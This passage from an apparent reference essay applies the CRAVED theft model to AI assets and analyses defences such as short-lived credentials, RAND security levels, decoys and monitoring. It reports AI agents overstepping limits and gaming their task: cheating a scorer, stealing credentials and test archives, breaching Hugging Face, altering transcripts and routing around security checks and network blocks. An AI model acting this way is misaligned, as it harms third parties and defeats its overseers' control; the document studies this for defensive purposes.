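To measure these motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. An agent could have several motives, and 66 also showed a wider interest in credentials or shared systems. When the AI model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

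The two accounts differ less than they first appear to, because most of these agents had both motives. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal either a solution or something about the scorer. What the agents took doesn't settle which explanation is better, because the test archives could have served both purposes and neither report describes how the agents used their contents. The best evidence for the scorer explanation is that the agents already had the flags. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no genuine solution to steal.

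The difference helps predict what such agents will take. An answer key is a particular file, but clues about a scorer could be in code, logs, datasets or messages, so an agent looking for them has reason to search almost everywhere.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The period they were asked to cover, June 26 to July 13, excluded the agents' behaviour during training in May and the theft of OpenAI's secrets on July 19. Nearly all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely for most of the reading on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

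These copies made mistakes, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully. They also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as tests, and could not rule out alterations they had missed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

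OpenAI's account has a different weakness because the company was investigating itself. But it had fuller access to its own systems, and it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

Both accounts fit a model cheating to finish a task much better than one trying to keep itself running. Wijk and colleagues found agents volunteering for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that other agents could learn from the results. An agent that mainly wanted to keep running would have had good reason to refuse. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue", meaning it had not rebelled, but had cheated at something it was asked to do. The agents still took things that nobody had authorised them to take, and Hugging Face's losses were the same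 whatever the motive.

### What CRAVED would have predicted

Someone who applied Clarke's list before the attack would probably have expected the agents to begin with exposed credentials, which were tiny, available to anyone who searched, and valuable for the access they gave. They would also have expected the agents to choose a test archive of a few hundred megabytes over a terabyte of weights. But these predictions were right partly because the agents had little use for weights, so the incident is a poor test of how much size matters.

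The list would have been wrong about disposability, the property with the best support in the studies of game consoles and parrots. The agents had no buyers, didn't need any, and gave away what they found. The agent that discovered the 14 credentials posted them on the message board, where hundreds of others could use them.

A human thief would usually have reason to keep such a find secret, since extra users could alert the owner. The agents had less reason for secrecy. Many faced the same obstacle, so a discovery by one could help them all, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings. In the sample of 100, the AI model identified helping other agents as a motive for 21. One agent, unusually for the board, reasoned as a human thief might and considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the records it wanted, in case use by many other agents led someone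 to fix the flaw.

Sharing did make the theft easier to trace. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and realised that its own agents were responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected its data.

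The agents seem to have cared about concealment mainly when it affected their next step. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but very little about hiding from people. One agent chose a particular stolen credential to request access to a restricted dataset because the account looked well established and the owner seemed more likely to approve the request. CRAVED doesn't cover how well established an account looks, although this made the credential more useful than another of the same size and kind.

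Clarke's list also gives little guidance on how many attempts a thief can make. A burglar who expects to fail 999 times in 1,000 has little reason to try, but 17,600 attempts at the same odds would produce about 18 successes. Agents that lose little by failing and tell each other what worked can reach targets that a person would dismiss as too difficult, so a well-guarded asset may be more available to them than it looks.

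In rare cases, the agents chose to leave a useful asset alone even though it was within reach. The borrowed Modal machine contained login details for an email account, and one agent considered using them to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked the message board for approval, and accepted the decision when another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it had a key that would have let it.

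The agents' choice of Hugging Face would have been the hardest thing to predict. They went there because of what they believed it might hold, and the investigators found no sign that they learned anything there that would have helped them fool the scorer. An owner who ranked its assets by what they actually contained could miss one that agents wanted because they were wrong about its contents.

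## Which assets rank highest, and for whom?

The OpenAI agents were looking for test data and didn't need buyers, so their choices are a poor guide to what a seller of stolen keys would take. Any ranking has to specify who is taking the assets, but it can start from the assets' properties.

The ratings below are this reference's own untested judgements. They assume the thief is an outsider who breaks in over a network, and "high" always means more attractive to the thief. The weights rated are those of a leading closed model, and the training data is expert-written, since bulk web text is free to download.

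| Asset | Portability | Resale value | Concealability | Availability | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Low: about a terabyte | Low: few buyers could run them | Medium: hard to take unseen, easy to use in private | Low: on guarded servers | Medium: months, until open models catch up |
| Training data | High: fits on a memory stick | Medium: samples show quality, but buyers are few | High: hard to trace once a model has trained on it | Medium: outside suppliers hold copies | High: still useful to weaker models |
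| Research secrets | High: some fit in a person's memory | Low: a buyer has to see a method to judge it | High: a rival can say it had the same idea | Medium: many employees know some | Medium: until someone publishes or rediscovers them |
| API keys and other credentials | High: often about 100 characters | High: one request shows that a key works | Low: the provider records each use | High: scattered through code and settings files | Low: until the owner cancels them |
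| Computing credits | Medium: no file to move, but tied to an account | Medium: buyers expect steep discounts | Medium: no bill until the balance runs out | Medium: the thief needs a login | Low: until spent, cancelled or expired |

The high resale rating for keys is the best supported. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and take payment in yuan. The foreign accounts they use may not be stolen, but a thief could sell keys to the same customers.

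*黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (龙), a report on an interview with Google's chief threat analyst, describes dark-web access to leading models at discounts of up to 97 percent. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if the provider bans the first account, so their customers have little reason to care that keys are short-lived. The sellers, however, have to keep finding new ones.

The low resale rating for research secrets is less certain. In September 2026 someone offered what appeared to be code from Mistral, the French developer, for sale. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that the code looked much like code that had leaked in May. Code is easier to sell than an idea because the seller can show part of it, but a buyer may struggle to tell a new theft from an old leak.

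Anyone selling stolen weights would have to compete with free models. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes sellers who pass off ordinary models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. Researchers examined the leaked source code of one service and found an open Mistral model with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid, which at those prices would have earned the seller between $12,000 and $140,000 without having to steal a model.

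Adding up the ratings would give a misleading total. Bowers and Johnson reproduce a checklist that scores consumer products out of 20 on the CRAVED properties. It gives up to five points for enjoyment, including one for being fashionable, but only three for ease of disposal. An API key would lose all five enjoyment points, a quarter of the total. How much each property matters also depends on the thief's circumstances. Newman and Clarke note that resale, for example, can depend on whether there is a willing buyer or a fence (a dealer in stolen goods) nearby.

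### Five takers, different orders

The next table ranks the assets by how much each taker would want to have them. The rogue model has two rows because a model stuck on a task needs different assets from one trying to keep running.

| Taker | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reseller | Credentials | Computing credits | Training data | Research secrets | Weights |
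| Rival developer | Research secrets | Training data | Weights | Credentials | Computing credits |
| State service | Weights | Research secrets | Credentials | Training data | Computing credits |
| Insider | Research secrets | Training data | Weights | Computing credits | Credentials |
| Rogue model, to finish a task | Credentials | Training data | Research secrets | Computing credits | Weights |
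| Rogue model, to keep running | Credentials | Weights | Computing credits | Research secrets | Training data |

Weights rank last for a criminal reseller and first for a state service, mainly because the state can run a stolen model itself and doesn't need a buyer. But a criminal who plans to demand a ransom from the developer might well rank the weights first too.

A state might also prefer research secrets if its main aim were to help its own companies catch up. A stolen model would give them a rival's current capabilities, but a good method could also help them build their next model.

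Rival developers need a released model's weights less because they can distil the model, training their own on its answers. Research secrets and expert data help them in ways that those answers can't.

The insider's order is similar because many insiders are leaving for a rival. Credentials come last because an employee already has some, and the employer may have a short list of people who could have leaked a given key. Running private jobs on company machines is easier to pass off as work. An insider with a grievance or a cause might choose differently. The people who leaked models from Meta and Mistral gave the weights away, which a thief seeking money or a new job would not do.

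Credentials would rank much higher if the table ranked assets by how much they help a thief get other assets. An outsider who wants weights or internal research messages usually needs somebody's password first, so credentials are useful to nearly everyone on the list. Thieves can also find them far beyond AI companies, and the victims of stolen AI access that Sugue describes included companies in financial services, retail and transport.

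A rarely stolen asset can be at greater risk than one stolen often. Bowers and Johnson distinguish the number of thefts from the rate per item, noting that thieves take many mobile phones partly because there are so many. In an invented example, if thieves took 100,000 of 50 million API keys in a year and copied one of 40 leading models, keys would account for nearly all the thefts, but the theft rate would be 0.2 percent for keys and 2.5 percent for models.

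### Changing one condition at a time

Compressing a one-terabyte model a hundredfold would cut its transfer time at one megabyte a second from nearly 12 days to under three hours. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so thieves may benefit more from compression as models grow. Better compression would raise the portability rating for weights and a state's chance of stealing them. It would hardly change the order of preference, though, because a smaller file doesn't give a reseller more customers, and somebody still has to repair the damage compression does to the model.

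A one-terabyte model already fits on a single server, but that server is expensive and has room for few users. If leading models could run on one much cheaper server, a reseller could run a stolen model and sell access that no provider could cancel. Weights might then rise from last place to second for resellers. The weights would also be more useful to a rogue model trying to keep running, because it could use many more machines.

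The reseller's advantage might not last, because open-weight models would probably become cheaper to run too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers believe such models are helping China close the gap with the United States in AI capabilities. A reseller could charge only for whatever lead the stolen model still had.

If providers cancelled every stolen key within a minute of its first use, few resellers could make a living from keys. A minute of stolen access would cost the victim about $200, assuming 20 cents a call and the pace of the eight-hour theft that Google Threat Intelligence Group described. Training data might then become the resellers' first choice, since providers can also cut off the access that computing credits depend on.

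A program could still use one credential to create another within a minute, so thieves and rogue models would look for administrator accounts and signing keys, as OpenAI's agents did. Providers would also have to recognise the misuse immediately, which is difficult when a thief makes only a few ordinary requests.

A model that is never released would change the rival's ranking most. With no answers to distil, the rival might move weights from third place to first. It could run the stolen model privately, train its own model on its answers and sell only that second model. Outsiders would be unlikely to recognise the original's style because they would never have seen it.

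The weights would be harder to reach, though, since the developer would have no reason to give copies to partners or put them on servers for customers. A reseller would gain little from the secrecy, because customers want models they have heard of and there would be no official price to undercut.

### Can the list explain anything?

A critic could say that CRAVED can be made to fit whatever thieves have already taken. Bowers and Johnson describe frequent thefts of incense, bath salts, decongestants and drinking straws from American supermarkets, none of which looks like a hot product by itself. The thefts made sense only once researchers realised that people used the items together to make drugs, get high or recover afterwards.

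The CRAVED list is so flexible that it can seem to explain almost any choice. *An application of CRAVED to the choice of victim in sexual homicide*, for example, measures "concealable" partly by whether the killer hid the body and whether the case remained unsolved. Those are facts about what happened during and after the crime, so they can't show why the killer chose that victim.

The same criticism applies to much of the ranking. Anyone who rates keys in late 2026 already knows that criminals sell them, so putting keys first for resellers describes the market without predicting much. The ranking is more useful where later events could show it to be wrong. If resellers began trading leading developers' weights in large numbers while free models were nearly as good, it would be wrong to rank weights last for them. If state services repeatedly reached both weights and expert data but took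 only the data, it would also be wrong to rank weights above expert data for those services.

Setting the definitions before looking at new thefts would also help. "Easy to sell" should mean that a seller can find and satisfy a buyer, whether or not a theft has happened. Under that definition, CRAVED was wrong about OpenAI's agents because they had no buyers.

### Thefts nobody noticed

Known thefts are a biased sample, and the bias is probably worst for copied files such as weights. Criminologists have a similar problem with lists of goods recovered from shoplifters, which leave out whatever uncaught shoplifters took. Those goods may have been easier to hide. Store detectives also watch the products they expect to lose, so they catch more people stealing them.

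Shops can partly correct for this by counting their stock. *Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods* describes a 2010 study that used shrinkage, the stock that retailers can't account for, to list the 50 products that caused the largest losses. Shrinkage includes thefts that nobody saw, but also damage and mistakes. Bowers and Johnson cite an estimate that it costs retailers 1.36 percent of their sales worldwide. An AI company can't detect the theft of its weights this way, because the original file stays on the server when someone copies it.

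A simple calculation shows how little the lack of known cases rules out. If a fraction r of weight thefts becomes public and there have been k thefts, the chance that none is public is

(1 − r)ᵏ,

assuming that each theft comes to light independently. Suppose r is 10 percent, which is an invented figure. Five thefts would all stay secret 59 percent of the time, and 20 would do so 12 percent of the time. If only 1 percent became public, even 20 thefts would probably all stay secret.

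Undetected thefts by states would strengthen the case for ranking weights first for states, but would affect the ranking for resellers much less. A reseller can hide from the victim but has to reach customers, so researchers who watch criminal markets would have a fair chance of seeing a regular trade in leading models, though they could miss occasional private sales.

### Patient thieves

Most of the evidence for CRAVED comes from studies of burglars, shoplifters, car thieves and poachers, who can usually take something else if one target is too difficult. An intelligence service, by contrast, may have orders to get one particular model and years to do it.

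A thief's resources affect what is worth taking. Bowers and Johnson report that burglars in the centre of Northampton, an English town, were mostly on foot and took cash and jewellery, while those in the suburbs came by car and took electrical goods. Likewise, the low ratings for the portability and availability of weights should matter less to a state service than to an ordinary criminal, because the service has skilled staff, money to recruit insiders and time to move a large file slowly.

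But professional thieves still have limits. In the virtual-reality study, experienced burglars were choosier than novices. For a patient state, shelf life may matter most, since a model that takes a year to steal could be no better than the free ones by then.

A state might do better to stay in the network and copy new models and research as they appear. The espionage group that Ticong describes stayed in a network for more than a year. Lasting access could therefore be more valuable to a state than any single model. The state's row is the least certain in the table, both because of this possibility and because no public case shows a state choosing between a leading developer's assets.

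### Attractiveness and harm

Thieves choose what to steal by its value to them, which can be far less than the owner's loss. Bowers and Johnson cite an estimate that a lost laptop costs its owner nearly $50,000 on average, including replacement, data breaches and lost intellectual property. Someone who steals a laptop to sell may get a few hundred dollars for it.

The gap could be far wider for AI assets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves steal 1,000 API keys a year from a company and its customers, and each theft costs $20,000, for a total of $20 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights of the company's best model and causes a $10 billion loss. That costs $100 million a year on average, five times as much as the key thefts.

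In general, the expected yearly harm is

H = a × s × L,

where a is the number of attempts in a year, s is the chance that each succeeds and L is the average loss from a success. Attractiveness mainly affects a. In the example, two attempts a year on the weights with a 0.5 percent chance each would give roughly the 1 percent risk. If better compression raised the chance of success to 5 percent, the expected harm would rise tenfold to $1 billion, even if nobody wanted the weights any more than before.

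The company's own records would probably not show this. At a 1 percent yearly risk, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody steals the weights in ten years. Over the same period, the company and its customers would lose $200 million to key thefts, and the company's managers could easily conclude that key theft was the only serious problem.

The comparison also depends on the yearly risk that the weights are stolen, which nobody can measure well. The two kinds of theft would have the same expected cost if that risk were 0.2 percent, and at 0.1 percent key theft would have twice the expected cost of weight theft. Ten years without a theft would hardly help to distinguish a 1 percent yearly risk from a 0.1 percent one, since the chance of ten such years is 90 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second.

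The developer would not necessarily bear all $10 billion of the harm. If a foreign government used stolen weights to break into hospitals or power networks, much of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer.

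## What should be protected first, and how?

A company can reduce the expected harm from theft by making attempts rarer, less likely to succeed, or less harmful when they do. Criminologists know most about the first two. In the 1970s and 1980s, Ronald Clarke and colleagues at the Home Office developed situational crime prevention, which tries to change the circumstances of a crime instead of the people who commit it. An owner can make theft harder with a steel door, make it riskier with a camera, or make the stolen item worth less to the thief, as with a car radio that needs a code after someone removes it.

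### Do thieves just take something else?

Protecting one thing sometimes hardly pushes thieves toward another, though the usual objection is that it will. Criminologists call this shift displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 31*, a guide for American police, describes how criminals in the early 1990s used scanners near airports and hotels to pick up the numbers that mobile phones transmitted. They programmed the numbers into stolen phones, and the original owners got the bills. In the six months to June 1996, phone companies wrote off nearly $450 million in such charges.

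The companies then introduced several technologies that made the numbers harder to steal or use. One was authentication, in which the network sends a phone a puzzle that only the genuine phone can solve, so an intercepted number is useless alone. By December 1999 cloning had almost disappeared. The next most common fraud, opening an account under a false name, did not surge. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests this was because organised criminals could mass-produce cloned phones but not false accounts.

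A stolen API key is much like a cloned phone number, since both are short secrets that let a thief use a service at someone else's expense. The comparison is encouraging for AI providers because, like phone companies, they control the service that thieves want to use. But fraudsters can already use bots to open false AI accounts in bulk, so they might switch methods more easily than phone cloners did. The phone figures also have no comparison group, and some cloners may have moved to crimes that phone companies didn't count.

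Car thieves switched to older cars when Britain required steering locks only on new ones, from 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), a Home Office study by Pat Mayhew and colleagues, reported that new cars fell from about a fifth of the cars taken in London in 1969 to about a twentieth in 1973, while thieves took more older cars. West Germany had required locks on all cars, including old ones, in the early 1960s, and car theft there fell sharply.

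The difference suggests that partial protection leads thieves to change targets or methods. A reseller can use almost any provider's keys, so if one provider makes its keys hard to use, the reseller can switch to another's. A state that wants one particular model is less likely to change targets, but it can change its method. OpenAI's agents changed methods in July 2026, finding a new route to the internet within two days of OpenAI blocking the old one.

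### RAND's five attackers and five levels

How much protection an asset needs depends on who might try to take it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and described a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of research secrets, uses the same classes.

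| Class and level | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Some of the measures the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Amateurs | Extra login checks, access logs, no more access than a job needs |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
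| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, narrow ways to use the weights, decoys |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation |
| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | A completely isolated network for weights not in use by customers |

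Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A criminal reseller would usually be in OC2 or OC3, a rival's spies in OC3, and a state service in OC4 or OC5. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer that defends only against OC3 attackers assumes that no such state is interested in it.

Rogue models don't fit RAND's attacker classes well. Those classes are based on an attacker's people, time and money, but OpenAI's agents started from an insider's position, had some of the skills of a professional team, and needed less than a week.

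The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for data centres at that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

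### Keys and credits

A company can give each program a temporary credential that expires after, say, an hour, instead of a key that works until its owner cancels it. The program then has to prove its identity to get another. If someone left a temporary credential in public code, it would usually expire before a thief found it.

An hour can still be expensive. At 17 calls a second and 20 cents a call, roughly the pace of the fastest theft that Google's investigators described, a thief could spend about $12,000 before the credential expired. A spending cap limits this further. The most a thief can cost the owner with one credential is

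L = min(C, r × t),

where C is the cap, r is the rate of spending and t is the time until the credential expires or someone cancels it. With a cap of $500 a day, the same thief would have to stop after about two and a half minutes. A reseller who wanted to supply $100,000 worth of access a day would need 200 such keys, and would have to keep replacing them.

Spending caps do little against a patient thief who takes a small amount each day, but making keys expire works better. Caps can also cut off a customer's own busy program. A company could put strict caps on keys for testing and have someone review unusual spending on the rest. Only a separate account should be able to raise the caps, because an intruder who takes over the main account may otherwise remove them.

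Narrow permissions reduce what a thief can do with a credential that still works. A key might allow only one model, or work only from the company's own network. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found allowed uploading files as well as reading them, and the agents first got the company's own secrets through a file they uploaded. Read-only credentials would have blocked that upload, though the agents might have found another account to upload from.

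Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend "just-in-time" access, in which employees get powerful permissions only while they need them. Someone who steals an engineer's login at any other time can get into little more than the engineer's email.

To revoke a credential quickly, a company needs to know who has it. OpenAI had given many research programs the same credential for its shared software service. Sharing a credential makes misuse harder to trace, and cancelling it interrupts the work of everyone who uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads only after the service crashed in early July.

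Short-lived credentials also shift the risk to the system that issues them. In June, agents used the shared credential to get a legitimate renewal token, then submitted it with a forged administrator's credential. The service should have rejected the forgery, but a flaw made it return a genuine administrator's credential. In July, agents got the rebuilt service to issue access tokens valid for a year. A company that switches to one-hour credentials therefore has to guard its signing keys and issuing software more closely than any single credential it issues.

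Computing credits need some of the same limits. A provider can restrict a promotional balance to certain services, give it an early expiry date and check the customer's identity before approving a large number of chips. The checks would annoy start-ups, but a fraudster who opens thousands of accounts would have to pass them for each one.

### Weights

RAND treats keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections. Every additional copy gives thieves another place to try. If each place that holds a copy has an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, a company with 20 such places has about an 18 percent chance of losing the weights that year, while a company with three has about a 3 percent chance. The 1 percent is invented, and the risks to copies on the same network would not be independent.

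Some companies may not have done even this. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail a basic requirement of SL2.

Requiring several people to approve any copying of the weights mainly protects against insiders. Suppose 50 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of deciding to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one will is about 5 percent. If every copy needs two people's approval, at least two of the 50 have to decide to steal, and the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. This assumes that they decide independently and that approvers read what they approve. An outsider who stole two employees' credentials could get around the rule.

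The experts disagreed about how many employees should have any access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests reducing the conflict by giving most researchers software that lets them run or adjust a model without being able to read the whole file, which they never need to do.

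They were just as divided about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both sides are partly right. A limit can delay a theft by months, especially if the developer also checks answers for hidden data, but a thief can get around it by compressing the data or copying it to a portable drive.

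The experts overwhelmingly agreed on encrypted computation, usually called confidential computing. Companies already encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Normally, an intruder who controls the server can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the server can't read. The hardware first sends a signed report of the software it is running, and a separate system releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list.

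This would block the attack that Brown and colleagues studied, but it would not help if the approved software had a flaw that leaked the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use.

### Training data and research secrets

A company can't protect research secrets by keeping them on three servers, because its researchers have to know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make limiting who knows each secret the main defence. At the second of their five security levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and the fourth separates them with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

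Separation and the third level's controls on copying text and taking screenshots might each have limited what Linwei Ding could take from Google. But separation would also slow down honest researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The study warns that the top two levels would change how a company works, with restrictions on travel, remote work and social media.

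The fourth level includes "canary traps", which are false details planted deliberately. If a document has ten harmless details that can each take one of two forms, the owner can make 1,024 versions and give each reader a different one. When a version turns up at a rival, the owner knows whose copy leaked. A developer could also plant invented facts in its training data and later ask a rival's model about them.

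Two readers who compared their copies would notice the differences, and a thief who rewrote the document might remove them. False details could also mislead the company's own staff. Like a watermark in model weights, a planted marker helps prove a theft but doesn't prevent it. The evidence that marking deters thieves is poor. In one English town, police sent a property-marking kit to every household. The Home Office's *Targeting the markets for stolen goods* found that police recovered few marked items and saw little sign that the marks deterred thieves. Markers may deter employees more effectively, since they know the company has a list of everyone with a copy.

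A company can get an earlier warning of theft by planting decoys, such as a file labelled as model weights or a password that no honest employee has any reason to use, and setting off an alarm when anyone accesses the file or tries the password. Decoys are cheap and don't slow down research, so they make sense well before a company can afford strict separation.

### What companies have promised

Leading developers now describe their security partly by the attackers they hope to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant for its most capable models, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. These were meant mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, not states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework matched its recommendations to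 RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. It also noted that one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't adopt them.

The July 2026 intrusion led OpenAI to publish a more detailed plan that August. The company is narrowing or removing internet access across its research systems. High-risk programs may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, and must run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also adding decoys and using its own models to look for weaknesses before other agents find them.

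The plan also changes what staff do after an alarm. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. Staff traced it to the right test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

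An hour is a reasonable response time for the theft of weights. At one megabyte a second, an intruder could send out 3.6 gigabytes in that time, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. But an hour is too slow for smaller assets. At that rate, the larger of the two test archives that the agents took would take 12 minutes to send, and an API key would take almost no time.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. In August, the company was still developing tools to shut down tests across the organisation and to end them automatically if nobody answered an alert.

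Outsiders have checked parts of this work. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings and helped identify improvements. OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board review the changes. Less reassuringly, METR had earlier found that agents inside four leading developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic tested a different weakness, commercial software that a plan focused on weights could easily overlook.

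### Can anyone spoil the resale market?

Making stolen goods hard to sell should discourage anyone who steals for money. This is the idea behind the market reduction approach, which the criminologist Mike Sutton proposed in 1998. Sutton, Schneider and Hetherington (2001), in *Tackling Stolen Goods with the Market Reduction Approach*, report that thieves usually steal first and then look for a buyer. Some new burglars give up after two or three attempts because they can't sell what they took, while others sell everything the first time and carry on. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The market reduction approach to reducing property crime* adds that owners can help by making goods easier to trace and less useful to a buyer.

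Two English police forces tried the approach between 1999 and 2002, in areas that the evaluators call North Town and South Town. Officials in North Town inspected second-hand dealers 2,036 times in 18 months and built a database of 9,000 people who had sold goods to the dealers. South Town recruited shops to a voluntary scheme for recording sales, and its police also targeted people who dealt in stolen goods from home. The two projects led to about 380 arrests, although many were for burglary or theft rather than handling stolen goods.

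The effect on crime was mixed. In South Town, home burglary fell about as much as it did across the whole police force area, but burglary of other buildings fell significantly more than elsewhere. North Town showed no clear effect on either, though after a full-time police manager took over, home burglary fell by 9.4 percent there, compared with 7.1 percent in the rest of the force area. The Home Office warned that it is hard to attribute changes in overall burglary to such projects, because goods from several kinds of theft can pass through the same market.

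AI providers have an advantage over those police forces, because stolen access works only through the provider's own systems. A provider could buy access from a reseller, send an unusual request and search its logs for that request to find the stolen account. It could then warn the owner and look for other accounts used in the same way. This would cost little, but the provider would have to keep searchable logs, which some customers don't want for privacy reasons.

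Microsoft has taken resellers of stolen AI access to court. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. They used the credentials to get into AI services, disabled some of the safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making sexual images, including images of celebrities. Some members built the tools for this, others sold them at various prices, and the rest bought them.

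In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its amended complaint alleges that one of them controlled stolen keys for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had also identified two members in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

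After the suit, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people, apparently members themselves, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Other people published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. Microsoft presents the reaction as proof that the suit was a strong deterrent, but it gives no figures for thefts before and after. Resale services were still advertising openly in 2026, so the suit may have disrupted one group without much affecting the wider trade.

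Lawsuits are probably most useful against sellers who need a public website and a reputation, but they are slow, and a reseller in another country can open a new site in a day. Technical measures that make stolen keys stop working affect all resellers at once, as authentication did with phone cloners. Neither approach does much to protect weights or research secrets, because the likely thieves are states, rivals and insiders who don't need a public market.

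### Which defences work against models?

A rogue model isn't deterred by prison and usually doesn't need a buyer. It may also already have permissions that an outside thief would have to steal. The table compares how well some defences should work against three kinds of taker. These judgements are inferred from how each defence works, and nobody has tested the defences side by side.

| Defence | Outside thief | Employee with access | Model with access |
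|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Strong | Weak, since the employee can renew them | Weak while the model's task lets it renew them |
| Spending caps | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the theft of large files | Fail if the employee can use a drive | Slow copying out, but allow extra copies inside |
| Encrypted computation | Strong against someone who controls the server | Fairly strong | Weak if the model may start other models |
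| Approval by two people | Strong unless both accounts are stolen | Strong unless two collude | Strong if people do the approving |
| Separation of secrets | Strong | Strong | Strong unless the model works across compartments |
| Decoys | Good warning | Good warning | Good warning unless the model recognises them |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | Deter some | Deter many | No direct effect |

Legitimate access causes the most trouble. In May, OpenAI's agents built their first message board with credentials the company had given them for installing software. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, so checking only whether they had permission would not have caught them. Limiting what the credentials allowed would have worked better, for example by letting agents download software but not leave files for each other.

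AI assistants can also break down the separation between research teams. Security staff at leading developers told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they were increasingly worried about internal tools with access to large amounts of code. An employee who isn't allowed to see a project could ask such an assistant a question and get an answer that draws on that project. A company can reduce this risk by giving the assistant no more permissions than the person it is working for.

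Approval from a second agent adds little protection if both agents are working to finish the same task. People are slower, and may approve requests without reading them once they get hundreds a day. It is therefore better to save human approval for a few actions, such as copying weights, creating administrator accounts or starting a large new run.

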